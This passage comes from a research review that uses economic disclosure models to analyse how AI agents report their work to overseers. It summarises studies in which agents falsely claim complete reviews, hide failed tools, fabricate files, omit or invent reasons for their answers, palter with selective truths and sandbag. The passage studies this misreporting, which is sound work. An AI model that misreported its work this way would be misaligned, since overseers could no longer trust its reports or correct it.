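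However, the agents did not behave like senders with a disclosure threshold, who would report differently after missing one file than after missing most of them. The agents were about as likely to claim a complete review after reading less than a tenth of the material as after reading almost all of it. This looks more like a habit of writing reports that sound finished than a judgment about what to reveal. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, though they did not test this.

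The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which gives a rough measure of each review's quality. Agents that omitted the gap from their reports missed 42% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to find. An overseer would therefore have been wrong to assume that reports that didn't mention a gap came from the worst reviews.

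Delegation makes it harder to tell what the reporting agent knew. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to pass parts of the review to subagents (other instances that work on their behalf), more runs covered every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. The agent writing the report may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement in the system card for Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, that it "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A full log of the run can show that a subagent skipped a file without showing that the reporting agent found out.

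Developers have begun to track such reports themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Both labels describe false statements, so they could miss a report that left out the gap.

### Agents whose tools fail

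Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents report obstacles by giving 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 200 tasks with broken tools or unsuitable files. When the file reader did not work, 62.5% of replies on average failed to report it, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but lacked the information needed, 76.4% of replies did not mention the problem. In a third set of tasks, a file with a similar name was in the same folder, and agents answered from it without telling the user in 53.6% of cases.

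In other tasks, agents had to download a document but had no tool for doing so. In 72.0% of these cases they did not report the failure, and in 22.3% they made up a file and presented it as the real one. The made-up files are false statements. The other figures mix omissions, such as moving on to the next task without mentioning the failed download, with false claims, such as guessing a drug dose and presenting it as coming from the user's file. Guo and colleagues call both deception, which they define by the gap between reported and actual success, whatever the agent intended.

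In Dye's model, a manager with bad news passes for one with no news. These agents do the reverse, answering as if they had read a file they could not read. Dye's model excludes this because it assumes evidence cannot be forged, but an agent can write an answer such as "B" whether or not it has read anything. The overseer has real doubt about what the agent knew, but much of the time the agent is pretending to know more than it does.

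It is harder to tell whether the agents overlooked the failure or withheld it. Some logs contain a line such as "Extracted value: None" just before a confident figure, so the agent had the relevant fact when it answered. But Guo and colleagues point out that tool errors appear as brief remarks in a long stream of text, and that agents may treat them as minor glitches.

A fixed reply format can also keep an agent from reporting a failure. Many tasks required one, such as a single choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent with no room for a caveat is much like a sender with no evidence, because it cannot disclose a failure even if it knows of one. An overseer can reduce q in this case by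 allowing a longer answer.

Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still didn't report between 25% and 50% of failures. Training against deception may have helped too, though unevenly. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained this way, always reported when the requested document did not exist, but it failed to report a broken file reader 62.5% of the time.

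### Reports from ordinary work

Sabotaged tools and demanding file reviews may produce more bad reports than everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared the reports with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They did not count omissions, so a report that left out a failed test but said nothing false would count as faithful. The sessions came from developers who work in public repositories and had agreed to share their logs, so results may differ for company projects.

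Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Several cases show how an agent can make a false claim without hiding anything it knew. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, filtered the output to lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". The filter would have kept any error messages out of the agent's context. Another agent reported that its fix was running in production because a health check had passed, apparently overlooking that the check's result named an older version of the software.

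The filtered output also conflicts with Dye's assumption that senders are informed at random. An agent partly decides what it will know, by filtering its tools' output or by stopping before reading the last file. If graders are lenient towards agents that did not know about a problem, training may favour agents that do not look for problems.

Software with access to the records can find most of the false claims in a report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads a report together with the record of the work that preceded it. The detector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught 60% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. But both methods check only the claims a report makes, so they don't look for facts it omits.

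Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to omit information. In one case, an agent listed seven places where it had added a feature, and one of them was wrong. Deleting the whole list would have removed the error along with the six true entries. They propose testing graders on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to see whether the accurate one gets the best reporting score.

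### How a log changes the doubt

Even with a log, an overseer will often have time only to search quickly for whether a test ran, not to read the output. The overseer can then tell whether an agent ran the test, but not whether the agent overlooked the result.

The planted defects give some idea of how often agents overlook things. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context. The agents had been given the task of finding such defects and had no obvious reason to hide them, so they probably overlooked most of the remaining 17%. But the evidence was often spread over several files, and agents would probably overlook a plain test result less often.

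Suppose that a quarter of agents in the running example run no test and that 17% of the others overlook their result. The overall chance that an agent is uninformed is then about 0.38, and the disclosure threshold is also about 0.38. If the overseer can see which agents ran a test, it rates those that did not at 0.5. Among those that did, the chance q of being uninformed is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.29. So 29% of the agents that noticed their result still hide it, compared with 38% when the overseer can't see which agents ran a test. If agents overlooked only 2% of results, 12% of those that noticed theirs would hide it. Even when the overseer has a perfect record of which tests ran, some agents can therefore withhold their results, as long as it remains believable that they did not notice them.

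### Facts in the reasoning that the answer omits

A model's chain of thought can help show whether it overlooked a fact or withheld it. If the reasoning discusses a fact that the answer omits, the model did not overlook it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the reasoning and answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or an answer key obtained without authorization.

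Young kept the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint recommended, and searched the model's reasoning and answer for words associated with the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. Of the 7,056 answers that did not mention the hint, 82% came with reasoning that did, so an overseer that read the reasoning would have found most of these omissions.

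Young did not count how many of these cases were pure omissions. In a reading of about 60 cases, the most common pattern was an answer consisting of a single letter, with no mention of the hint or any reasoning. Some answers gave false explanations instead. In one, DeepSeek-R1 chose the hinted option on a medical question and justified it with a physiological mechanism that did not appear in its reasoning.

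The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned it. Models left the hint out of the answer after mentioning it in the reasoning in 38.7% of cases when it was a professor's opinion, 62.7% when it was an unauthorized answer key, and 72.2% when it was the model's own earlier answer. A tendency to hide what looks bad could explain why the rate was higher for the answer key than for the professor's opinion, but not why it was highest for the model's own earlier answer, which is hardly embarrassing.

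The keyword search misses paraphrases such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". It also counts ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which may appear in the reasoning without referring to the hint. The reasoning typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer might be one letter, so accidental matches probably inflate the count for the reasoning more than the count for the answer. Answers cut short by a length limit may account for up to another three percentage points. The 11.8% of cases with no mention in either text are also uncertain, because a model can pick the hinted option through an ordinary mistake rather than because of the hint.

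A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of nearly the same cases, used a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For the professor's opinion, the judge found an acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases, whereas the keyword search found a mention of the professor in more than 97%. A mention shows that the model noticed the fact, but not what the model did with it.

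### The dispute over unspoken hints

Many researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it does not mention a hint that changed the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such reasoning may only be incomplete. A model's computation is spread over many parts of its network, and a short text cannot describe all of it. Reasoning that leaves out one influence may still describe others correctly.

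To test this, they took reasoning that did not mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. More than a fifth of the answers changed in many settings, and most changed in some, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's hint and attached it to the same question without the hint. The hinted option became more likely, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. An overseer reading such reasoning would see no sign that the hint had influenced it.

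Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model that leaves out the hint once would mention it on another attempt. With a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside the right option, extra attempts made almost no difference for these models. Extra attempts made Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, somewhat more likely to mention each of the three kinds of hint.

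The results from repeated attempts are the weakest part of the case. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. A judge that raises false alarms becomes more likely to flag at least one text as the number of texts grows, even if the model never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the judge's errors, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of their other tests on texts containing no hint words. They also consider the objection that many attempts merely pick out the occasional run in which a model happens to be faithful, and reply that such luck would have raised the figures similarly for every kind of hint.

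Both sides agree that models often don't mention the hint. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests on small models, at least 80% of the relevant texts left it out, and they accept the hint test as a useful measure of reporting. An overseer trying to find out what a model knew lacks the same information whether the reasoning is unfaithful or merely incomplete. The difference affects the remedy, because running the model again can help only if it would sometimes mention the fact.

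### How visible reasoning changes the doubt

In the earlier example, the overseer knows that the agents ran a test, and 17% of them overlooked the result. If the overseer can also read their reasoning, and it mentions 82% of the facts withheld from the report, as in Young's cases, the threshold for disclosure rises from 0.29 to 0.42. It rises because, as in Ebert and Schneider's model, an agent that is found out loses nothing by having tried to hide its result. But the overseer finds most of the hidden results, so the share of informed agents whose results stay hidden falls from 29% to about 8%. If the reasoning mentioned only half of the withheld facts, that share would be about 18%.

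These figures combine rates from different experiments, and a hint on a multiple-choice question differs from a failed test. The rate of 82% may also change with training. In the companion study, Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models learned in training to exploit hints that earned a reward, but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Whether a model mentions a fact in its reasoning can also depend on what the fact is. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a helpful hint, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't receive one.

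### Asking the system what it knew

Asking a sender whether it left anything out helps only if the sender can tell what influenced it and reports it truthfully. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting sentences into the reasoning of three open models. For example, the models had to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted text told them to leave out Einstein. The expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion and in between 7% and 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason given in the insertion.

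Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had not mentioned Einstein. When the inserted reason was plausible, such as the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 70.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3% and Qwen3-8B 14.2%. When the reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to 17.9%, 5.1% and 1.0%. Models often invented an explanation instead, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. Because these explanations are false, the models do not meet the condition that makes a direct question useful.

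The test is artificial because the models had not produced the inserted reasoning themselves. Hao and colleagues also describe asking the question after all 30,000 runs with an insertion, which would include runs where the name was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. Including those runs would make the models look less forthcoming than they were. Still, neither problem easily explains why the same models admitted plausible reasons so much more often than hateful ones. That pattern resembles the disclosure model, in which senders reveal acceptable facts and hide bad ones, except that the AI models also lied.

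Overseers may eventually learn more from internal measurements than from a model's own account. Hao and colleagues found that internal patterns associated with deception and with flattery were strongly active when models invented explanations. This correlation does not show that a model knew its explanation was false. Young also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found from internal activity that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out their reasoning. Even the full written reasoning may therefore come too late to show what decided the answer.

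An ability that a system has but does not use is even harder to detect, because a log records only what the system did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors could not reliably tell models trained to hide an ability from models that were hiding nothing. An overseer looking for unused abilities is in nearly the same position as Dye's investors, who cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none.

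## Not knowing how much evidence the sender has

An overseer may know that an agent received some test results but not how many. If the agent shows one pass, it may have no other results, or it may be withholding a failure. Dye's model excludes this uncertainty because its sender has either one fact or none. A sender with several facts can show the good ones and withhold the rest, and its report then looks the same as the complete report of a sender with less evidence.

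### One pass and a possible second result

Suppose an agent reports on a system that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system passes each test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The agent is equally likely to have received one result or two, regardless of the system's quality. It can show any of its results, but it cannot forge a result or prove that it has no others. The overseer knows all this and estimates the probability that the system is good. The agent wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

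If every agent shows its passes and hides its failures, a report of a single pass comes either from an agent whose only result is a pass (25% of all agents) or from one with a pass and a failure (16%). If the overseer could tell them apart, it would put the probability of a good system at 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Since it cannot, its estimate is the weighted average, (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.5)/0.41, or about 0.68.

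An agent that reports a pass and hides a failure therefore gains 0.18, while an agent whose only result is a pass loses 0.12. The second agent would like to distinguish itself, as the better senders do in the classical argument, but it would have to prove that it has no other result. If the overseer knew that every agent had two results, reporting a single pass would reveal the failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding it.

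### How to read an admitted failure

Of all agents, 25% have one failure and no other result, and 17% have two failures, so 42% have no pass to show. If they all stay silent, the overseer puts the probability of a good system at about 0.14. Every agent has at least one result, so the overseer already knows that a silent agent has a failure.

Whether these agents stay silent depends on how the overseer would judge an agent that showed one failure. If the overseer assumed that the agent had no other results, its estimate would be 0.2, and every silent agent would do better to show a failure. Agents will keep withholding their failures only if the overseer thinks an agent that shows one failure has about a 40% chance or more of having a second, and does not suspect it of hiding a pass. An overseer that treats an admitted failure exactly as it treats silence meets this condition, because 40%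 of agents without a pass have two failures.

In another equilibrium, every agent without a pass shows one failure, and agents with two failures hide the other. The overseer's estimate is again 0.14, so each agent gets the same rating as before.

### More results and finer grades

*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) describes Shin's 2003 model as an extension of Dye's to many pieces of evidence, each either good or bad. Under mild assumptions, the sender reveals every good piece and conceals every bad one, a strategy known as sanitization. The sender decides whether to reveal each piece regardless of what other evidence it has.

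A version with ten tests shows how the receiver should respond. Let a system's quality be the share of the tests it would pass, and let it pass each with probability r. For each test separately, the agent lacks the result with probability q. A test is missing from the report if the agent lacks the result or is hiding a failure, so the probability that the system would pass a missing test is

qr / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

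With r = 0.8 and q = 0.25, this is 0.5. If an agent shows six passes, the overseer counts each of the four missing tests as half a pass and rates the system at 0.8. An agent that received six passes and four failures has a system of quality 0.6, so it gains 0.2. An agent that received only the six passes has a system of expected quality 0.92, so it loses 0.12.

Pae (2005) models a firm that may hold up to two signals. When scores vary continuously, the choice of what to show is less obvious than with passes and failures, because a middling score may be worth showing. Suppose again that quality is the average of two test scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half the agents have both scores, a quarter have only the first and a quarter have only the second. If an agent shows a first score of 0.8, the chance that it lacks the second is one third. The overseer then faces Dye's problem for the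 second score, with q equal to one third, so the agent shows that score only if it is above about 0.37.

An agent that shows only its score of 0.8 gets a rating of 0.58. If its other score is 0.1, the correct rating would be 0.45, so it profits. If it never received the other score, the correct rating would be 0.65. If agents instead receive either both scores or neither, showing one score proves that the agent has the other, so it can no longer profit by showing a high score and withholding a low one.

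### Admitting something bad to look honest

A sender may also reveal some unfavourable evidence in order to seem honest. In Dziuda's 2011 model, as Jiang summarises it, some senders are strategic and others always reveal everything. The receiver discounts an honest sender's report less, so a strategic sender has a reason to imitate one.

Suppose half the agents in the two-result example are honest in this sense. An honest agent always has something to show, so silence would reveal that an agent is strategic. A strategic agent with two failures therefore shows one of them, as an honest agent with a single failure would. After seeing one failure, the overseer puts the chance that the system is good at 0.16, compared with 0.06 if it had seen both.

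The same reasoning can lead an agent to mix good and bad evidence. If every agent has three or four results, an honest agent would never report only two passes. A strategic agent with two passes and two failures can report both passes and one failure. If half the agents are honest and agents are equally likely to have three or four results, this report earns an estimate of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for the full record. Admitting a failure is therefore weak evidence that a report is complete, even though everything in it is true.

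In Jiang's hedge fund model, which has no honest senders, the manager has another reason to include bad evidence. The manager can drop the oldest returns but cannot pick out individual weeks. Suppose the last five weeks, from oldest to newest, were low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks and the last four each contain two more high returns than low ones, so investors who took the records at face value would consider them equally good. In the equilibrium Jiang studies, the manager discloses at least the four weeks, because a manager with a shorter history could not produce a record that long. The extra low return does not lower investors' opinion of the fund.

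### How to treat a sender who could hold more

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) models a receiver who chooses a reward for a sender. The sender wants the reward to be as high as possible and can disclose any part of its evidence. Under natural conditions, the receiver does no better by committing to a reward policy in advance, such as a promise to go easy on senders who admit hidden failures, than by choosing the reward after seeing the evidence.

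The two-result example shows why. An agent with a pass and a failure can always hide the failure, so the agent will reveal it only if the overseer promises an estimate at least as high as for a lone pass. The overseer would like to rate the lone pass higher, but then the agent will hide the failure. If the overseer promises enough to get the failure revealed, it can't act on what it learns. It keeps its errors smallest by giving the lone pass and the mixed result the same estimate, 0.68, which is also what it concludes without any promise.

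The equivalence holds for the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Hart and colleagues select it by assuming that senders tell the whole truth whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off, and that receivers take an unexpected report at face value. According to Rappoport, they also showed that adding a small chance of an honest sender leads to nearly the same outcome. In the example, as the share of honest agents shrinks towards zero, the estimate after one admitted failure falls to 0.14, the level at which an overseer treats the admission the same as silence.

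Rappoport asks which prior beliefs make a receiver more skeptical, using a definition of "more evidence" that works even when senders may hold different kinds, such as DNA samples and witness statements. One type of sender can imitate another if it can show everything the other has. A receiver expects more evidence under one belief than under another if it considers the imitator relatively more likely in every such pair. Rappoport proves that, in the receiver's best equilibrium, expecting more evidence makes it respond to every message at least as unfavourably, whatever its preferences. Conversely, a belief that makes receivers more skeptical whatever their preferences must be a belief that the sender has more evidence.

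The table shows this in the two-result example.

| Chance that the agent has two results | Estimate after one pass | Estimate after no pass | Estimate after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The receiver responds to how much evidence it believes the sender has, so an agent that has only one result also suffers when the overseer expects two. Rappoport connects this with a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence. A prosecutor should therefore prefer jurors who expect little evidence.

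If evidence accumulates, the receiver could also ask for a report before all of it has arrived. Rappoport finds that asking early never helps, whatever the receiver's preferences and prior beliefs, if and only if the sender's evidence reveals which investigations came before. A performance test of a prototype reveals that someone built the prototype first, but a collection of separate customer reviews does not reveal the order in which they arrived.

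### Selection in the laboratory

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 414 students from Columbia and New York University played a disclosure game for money. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls lettered A to D. In the red urn, 45% were A's and 10% were D's, and in the yellow urn these proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and showed the receiver up to a fixed number of those balls. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when this estimate was higher, and the receiver earned more on average when it was more accurate.

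Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, so the experiment tests how people select evidence and respond to selected evidence, but not the effect of uncertainty about how much evidence the sender has. Farina and colleagues show that the theory's main predictions still hold in a simple case where the number of draws is random and only the sender knows it.

Each pair played one of six versions, in which the sender drew between 1 and 50 balls and could show one or three. The table gives results for the last 15 of 30 rounds. The average grade counts an A as 4 and a D or an unshown ball as 1. It would be 2.5 if senders showed balls at random. The correlations measure how closely guesses followed the true colour. The predicted figures assume that senders show their best balls and receivers reason correctly. The next column uses the balls that senders actually showed, and the last also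 uses the receivers' actual guesses.

| Balls drawn / most that could be shown | Share of allowed balls shown | Average grade | Predicted correlation | With real senders | With real senders and receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 / 1 | 100% | 3.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 / 1 | 100% | 3.61 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 / 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
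| 10 / 3 | 95% | 3.24 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 / 3 | 97% | 3.54 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders could show everything they had drawn, they held back about a third of it. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed nearly the full number allowed and picked good ones. Requiring them to show the full number would therefore have changed little. Letting senders show three balls out of ten instead of one nearly doubled the information in their reports.

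Drawing more balls has two opposite effects. It helps a sender with a yellow urn find good balls, so good reports are weaker evidence of the urn's colour. It also makes poor balls rarer in reports, so a reported poor ball is stronger evidence of a yellow urn. With three slots, the second effect was larger between 3 and 10 balls, and the first was larger between 10 and 50.

When senders had 50 balls to choose from, they told receivers much more than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues attribute this to a minority they call deception-averse, who showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow. With 50 balls and three slots, these were 17% of senders and earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who played roughly as the theory predicts. Like Dziuda's honest senders, they gave up a profitable deception, but they chose evidence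 to match the colour rather than revealing all of it.

Receivers became more skeptical when the sender had more to choose from, but not skeptical enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 0.64 if the sender had drawn 50. If every sender had shown its best ball, the second figure should have been about 0.50, because almost any sample of 50 contains an A. Receivers who saw one selected ball still guessed 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the best response to what senders actually did.

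Selecting favourable facts can become less useful when there are more facts to choose from. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, study a person whose evaluator can take in only a share of the facts about them. In the best case for the person, the evaluator sees the most favourable share. If there is no prior reason to think some facts are more informative than others, the expected gain from this selection shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows, because each share, taken by itself, becomes less informative about the person.

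In the laboratory, each ball was equally informative no matter how many the sender drew. An AI agent's test results are closer to that case, since an agent can know in advance that a failed test counts against its work. Iakovlev and Liang note that their result can also fail when only a few facts matter and the evaluator can consider all of them.

### What agents' reports leave out

Developers who use coding agents usually see a short report of a long session. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored about 0.2 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

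Most of this omission is unavoidable, and the 9.4% figure mainly reflects how short the reports are. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so even a fair summary of that length could cover at most 7% of the actions. The average is slightly higher because reports on short sessions covered a larger share. Many actions are also file reads or searches, which an overseer seldom needs to hear about.

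If agents wrote less when their work went badly, reports should be less complete in sessions that needed correction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked this by identifying sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. After adjusting for session length and the number of actions and claims, reports in those sessions omitted only 1.6 percentage points more. Reports are therefore normally brief whether or not the work needed fixing. The comparison is rough because developers also change code for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes.

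A small difference in completeness is good evidence against agents saying less when they have more to hide, but weak evidence against selection, which can change which facts appear without changing how many. In the laboratory, senders with 50 balls filled nearly all their slots whatever the urn's colour, and the selection showed only in the letters. Similarly, an agent could make four claims about a good session and four about a bad one, choosing the most flattering each time. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often reports mention failed tests with how often they mention passed ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted actions without sorting them into favourable and unfavourable.

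Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent kept to its stated plan, its report matched what it did, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. This could come from a habit of summarising around the plan, and they do not claim that it shows intent. Either way, the reports convey changes of course poorly, even though an overseer may most want to know about them. Some reports also contained false claims, such as that all tests had passed when the log showed that none had run.

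An overseer can remove some of its doubt without reading the whole log. In the two-result example, it only needs to know how many results the agent received. A single shown pass then earns 0.8 if the agent received one result and 0.5 if it received two, so the agent no longer gains by hiding a failure. A program could count the results from the log. But the count is enough only if the overseer has time to read every result, because otherwise the agent can still choose the best ones to show.

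### True statements that mislead

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an investment adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. They measured paltering by AI assistants in a simulated shop, where each product had eight features. The assistant saw some or all of these features, but the customer saw only the price. A customer who heard about three good features therefore could not tell whether the assistant knew of any bad ones.

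The models were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, tested before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After training, far more answers received the top rating, and the frequency of paltering rose by 57.8%. In a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, paltering rose by only about 7.9%. Both models are small and long outdated, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

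Paltering was also associated with worse purchases. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading answer lowered the value customers got from their choices. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale after training, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed slightly above 0.5. A selective answer can thus do at least as much harm as an unsupported one. These estimates come from a statistical comparison of answers, so other differences between the answers could explain part of the loss.

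The classification depends on a language model's judgment that a true statement was meant to mislead. People making such judgments agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, although the model matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases. Training for approval also increased both paltering and outright false claims. When the assistants knew that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 12% to 68% after training. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a model that never lies would mislead by selection.

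## Costs of disclosing

So far, senders could show their evidence for free, and they hid only facts that would have lowered the receiver's estimate. But disclosure usually has a cost. A firm pays auditors to confirm its figures, and competitors can read them once they are public. If disclosing costs c, the sender will withhold even a fact somewhat better than the receiver assumes when revealing it would gain the sender less than c. The receiver then can't conclude from silence that the fact is the worst possible, even if it knows exactly what the sender has evidence about.

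Two papers from the early 1980s introduced a cost of disclosing. Jovanovic (1982) studied businesses that can disclose the quality of what they sell, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*. Verrecchia (1983) modeled a manager who knows something about a firm's value and chooses whether to tell investors.

### A fixed cost

An agent in the running example now gets x − c if it proves x, and P if it stays silent. It discloses when x − c is at least P, so the threshold is t = P + c. The qualities of silent agents are spread evenly from 0 to t, so their average, P, is t/2. These two equations give t = 2c and P = c.

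If the cost of disclosing, c, is 0.1, the lowest fifth of agents stay silent and the overseer rates them at 0.1. If c is 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody discloses. Smith shows that disclosure stops for any distribution once the cost is at least the gap between the best possible value and the average.

Unraveling starts as usual but stops before all agents disclose. Suppose all agents below 0.5 are initially silent, so the overseer rates them at 0.25. With c = 0.1, only those above 0.35 gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the rating of the silent agents falls to 0.175 and the threshold to 0.275. Each round moves the threshold half the remaining distance to 0.2.

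Only half of these silent agents, those below 0.1, profit from the overseer's ignorance. The overseer underrates the rest, who stay silent only to avoid the cost of disclosing.

A small disclosure cost causes less withholding than a small chance that the sender is uninformed. A cost of 0.01 leads 2% of senders to withhold, whereas a 1% chance of being uninformed leads about 9% of informed senders to withhold in Dye's model. But a large cost can make even senders with good news withhold. At a cost of 0.4, every sender with quality below 0.8 does so, while in Dye's model only informed senders of below-average quality ever withhold.

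The same cost also leads senders to withhold more often when their evidence is weak. Suppose an agent's tests are so noisy that the results can only move the overseer's estimate to between 0.25 and 0.75, with all values equally likely. A cost of 0.1 then leads agents to withhold results that point to less than 0.45, which is two fifths of results instead of one fifth. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, credits a later paper by Verrecchia with the general result that more precise information lowers the disclosure threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm.

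Agents are worse off on average when they can disclose, because the overseer's estimates average 0.5 whatever they do, and any disclosure costs are subtracted from that. When disclosure costs c = 0.1, four fifths of agents disclose and the average payoff is 0.42. The average payoff is lowest, at 0.375, when c = 0.25 and half of them disclose. Smith notes that a firm would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing.

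Jovanovic concluded that businesses disclose more than is best for society, and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. He warned that this conclusion seems to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. It also depends on what others can do with the information. Smith points out that disclosure that gives away a firm's secrets may benefit society, and an overseer deciding which work to use needs accurate estimates.

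The cost model suits cases where managers obviously have the information. Smith cites firms that redact contracts they must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and executives who refuse to give amounts, locations or dates on conference calls. Investors have little doubt that these firms and executives know the details, so Dye's model cannot explain why they withhold them. Researchers attribute the refusals to proprietary costs, the harm a firm suffers when others use its information. Zhu adds in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that such costs could shrink over time. This would lower the threshold, which could help explain why firms report some accounting figures late.

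### One equation for costs and doubt

The model of random costs by Bertomeu and colleagues, which treats missing evidence as an infinite cost, also covers a fixed cost and mixtures of the two. The receiver knows how likely each cost is, but not which one a particular sender faces. A sender discloses if x is at least P plus its own cost, so the estimate after silence satisfies

P = E[x | x < P + c].

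P appears on both sides because the estimate depends on which senders stay silent, which in turn depends on the estimate. Senders with different costs now have different disclosure thresholds, but there is still only one P to solve for.

If costs do not depend on quality, the condition has a more convenient form. Let S(g) be the probability that a sender's cost is greater than g. A sender whose quality exceeds P by g stays silent with probability S(g), so

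E[(x − P)·S(x − P)] = 0.

The total amount by which the receiver underrates some silent senders must equal the total amount by which it overrates others. In the running example, the overrated senders have qualities between 0 and P, and their total gain is P²/2. With a fixed cost, the underrated senders have qualities between P and P + c, and their total loss is c²/2, so P = c. In Dye's model, the underrated senders are the uninformed ones with qualities above P, and their total loss is q(1 − P)²/2. Setting this equal to P²/2 gives the earlier solution, P = √q / (1 + √q).

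When both obstacles are present, every agent within c above P is silent, and beyond that only the uninformed are. The condition becomes

P² = (1 − q)c² + q(1 − P)².

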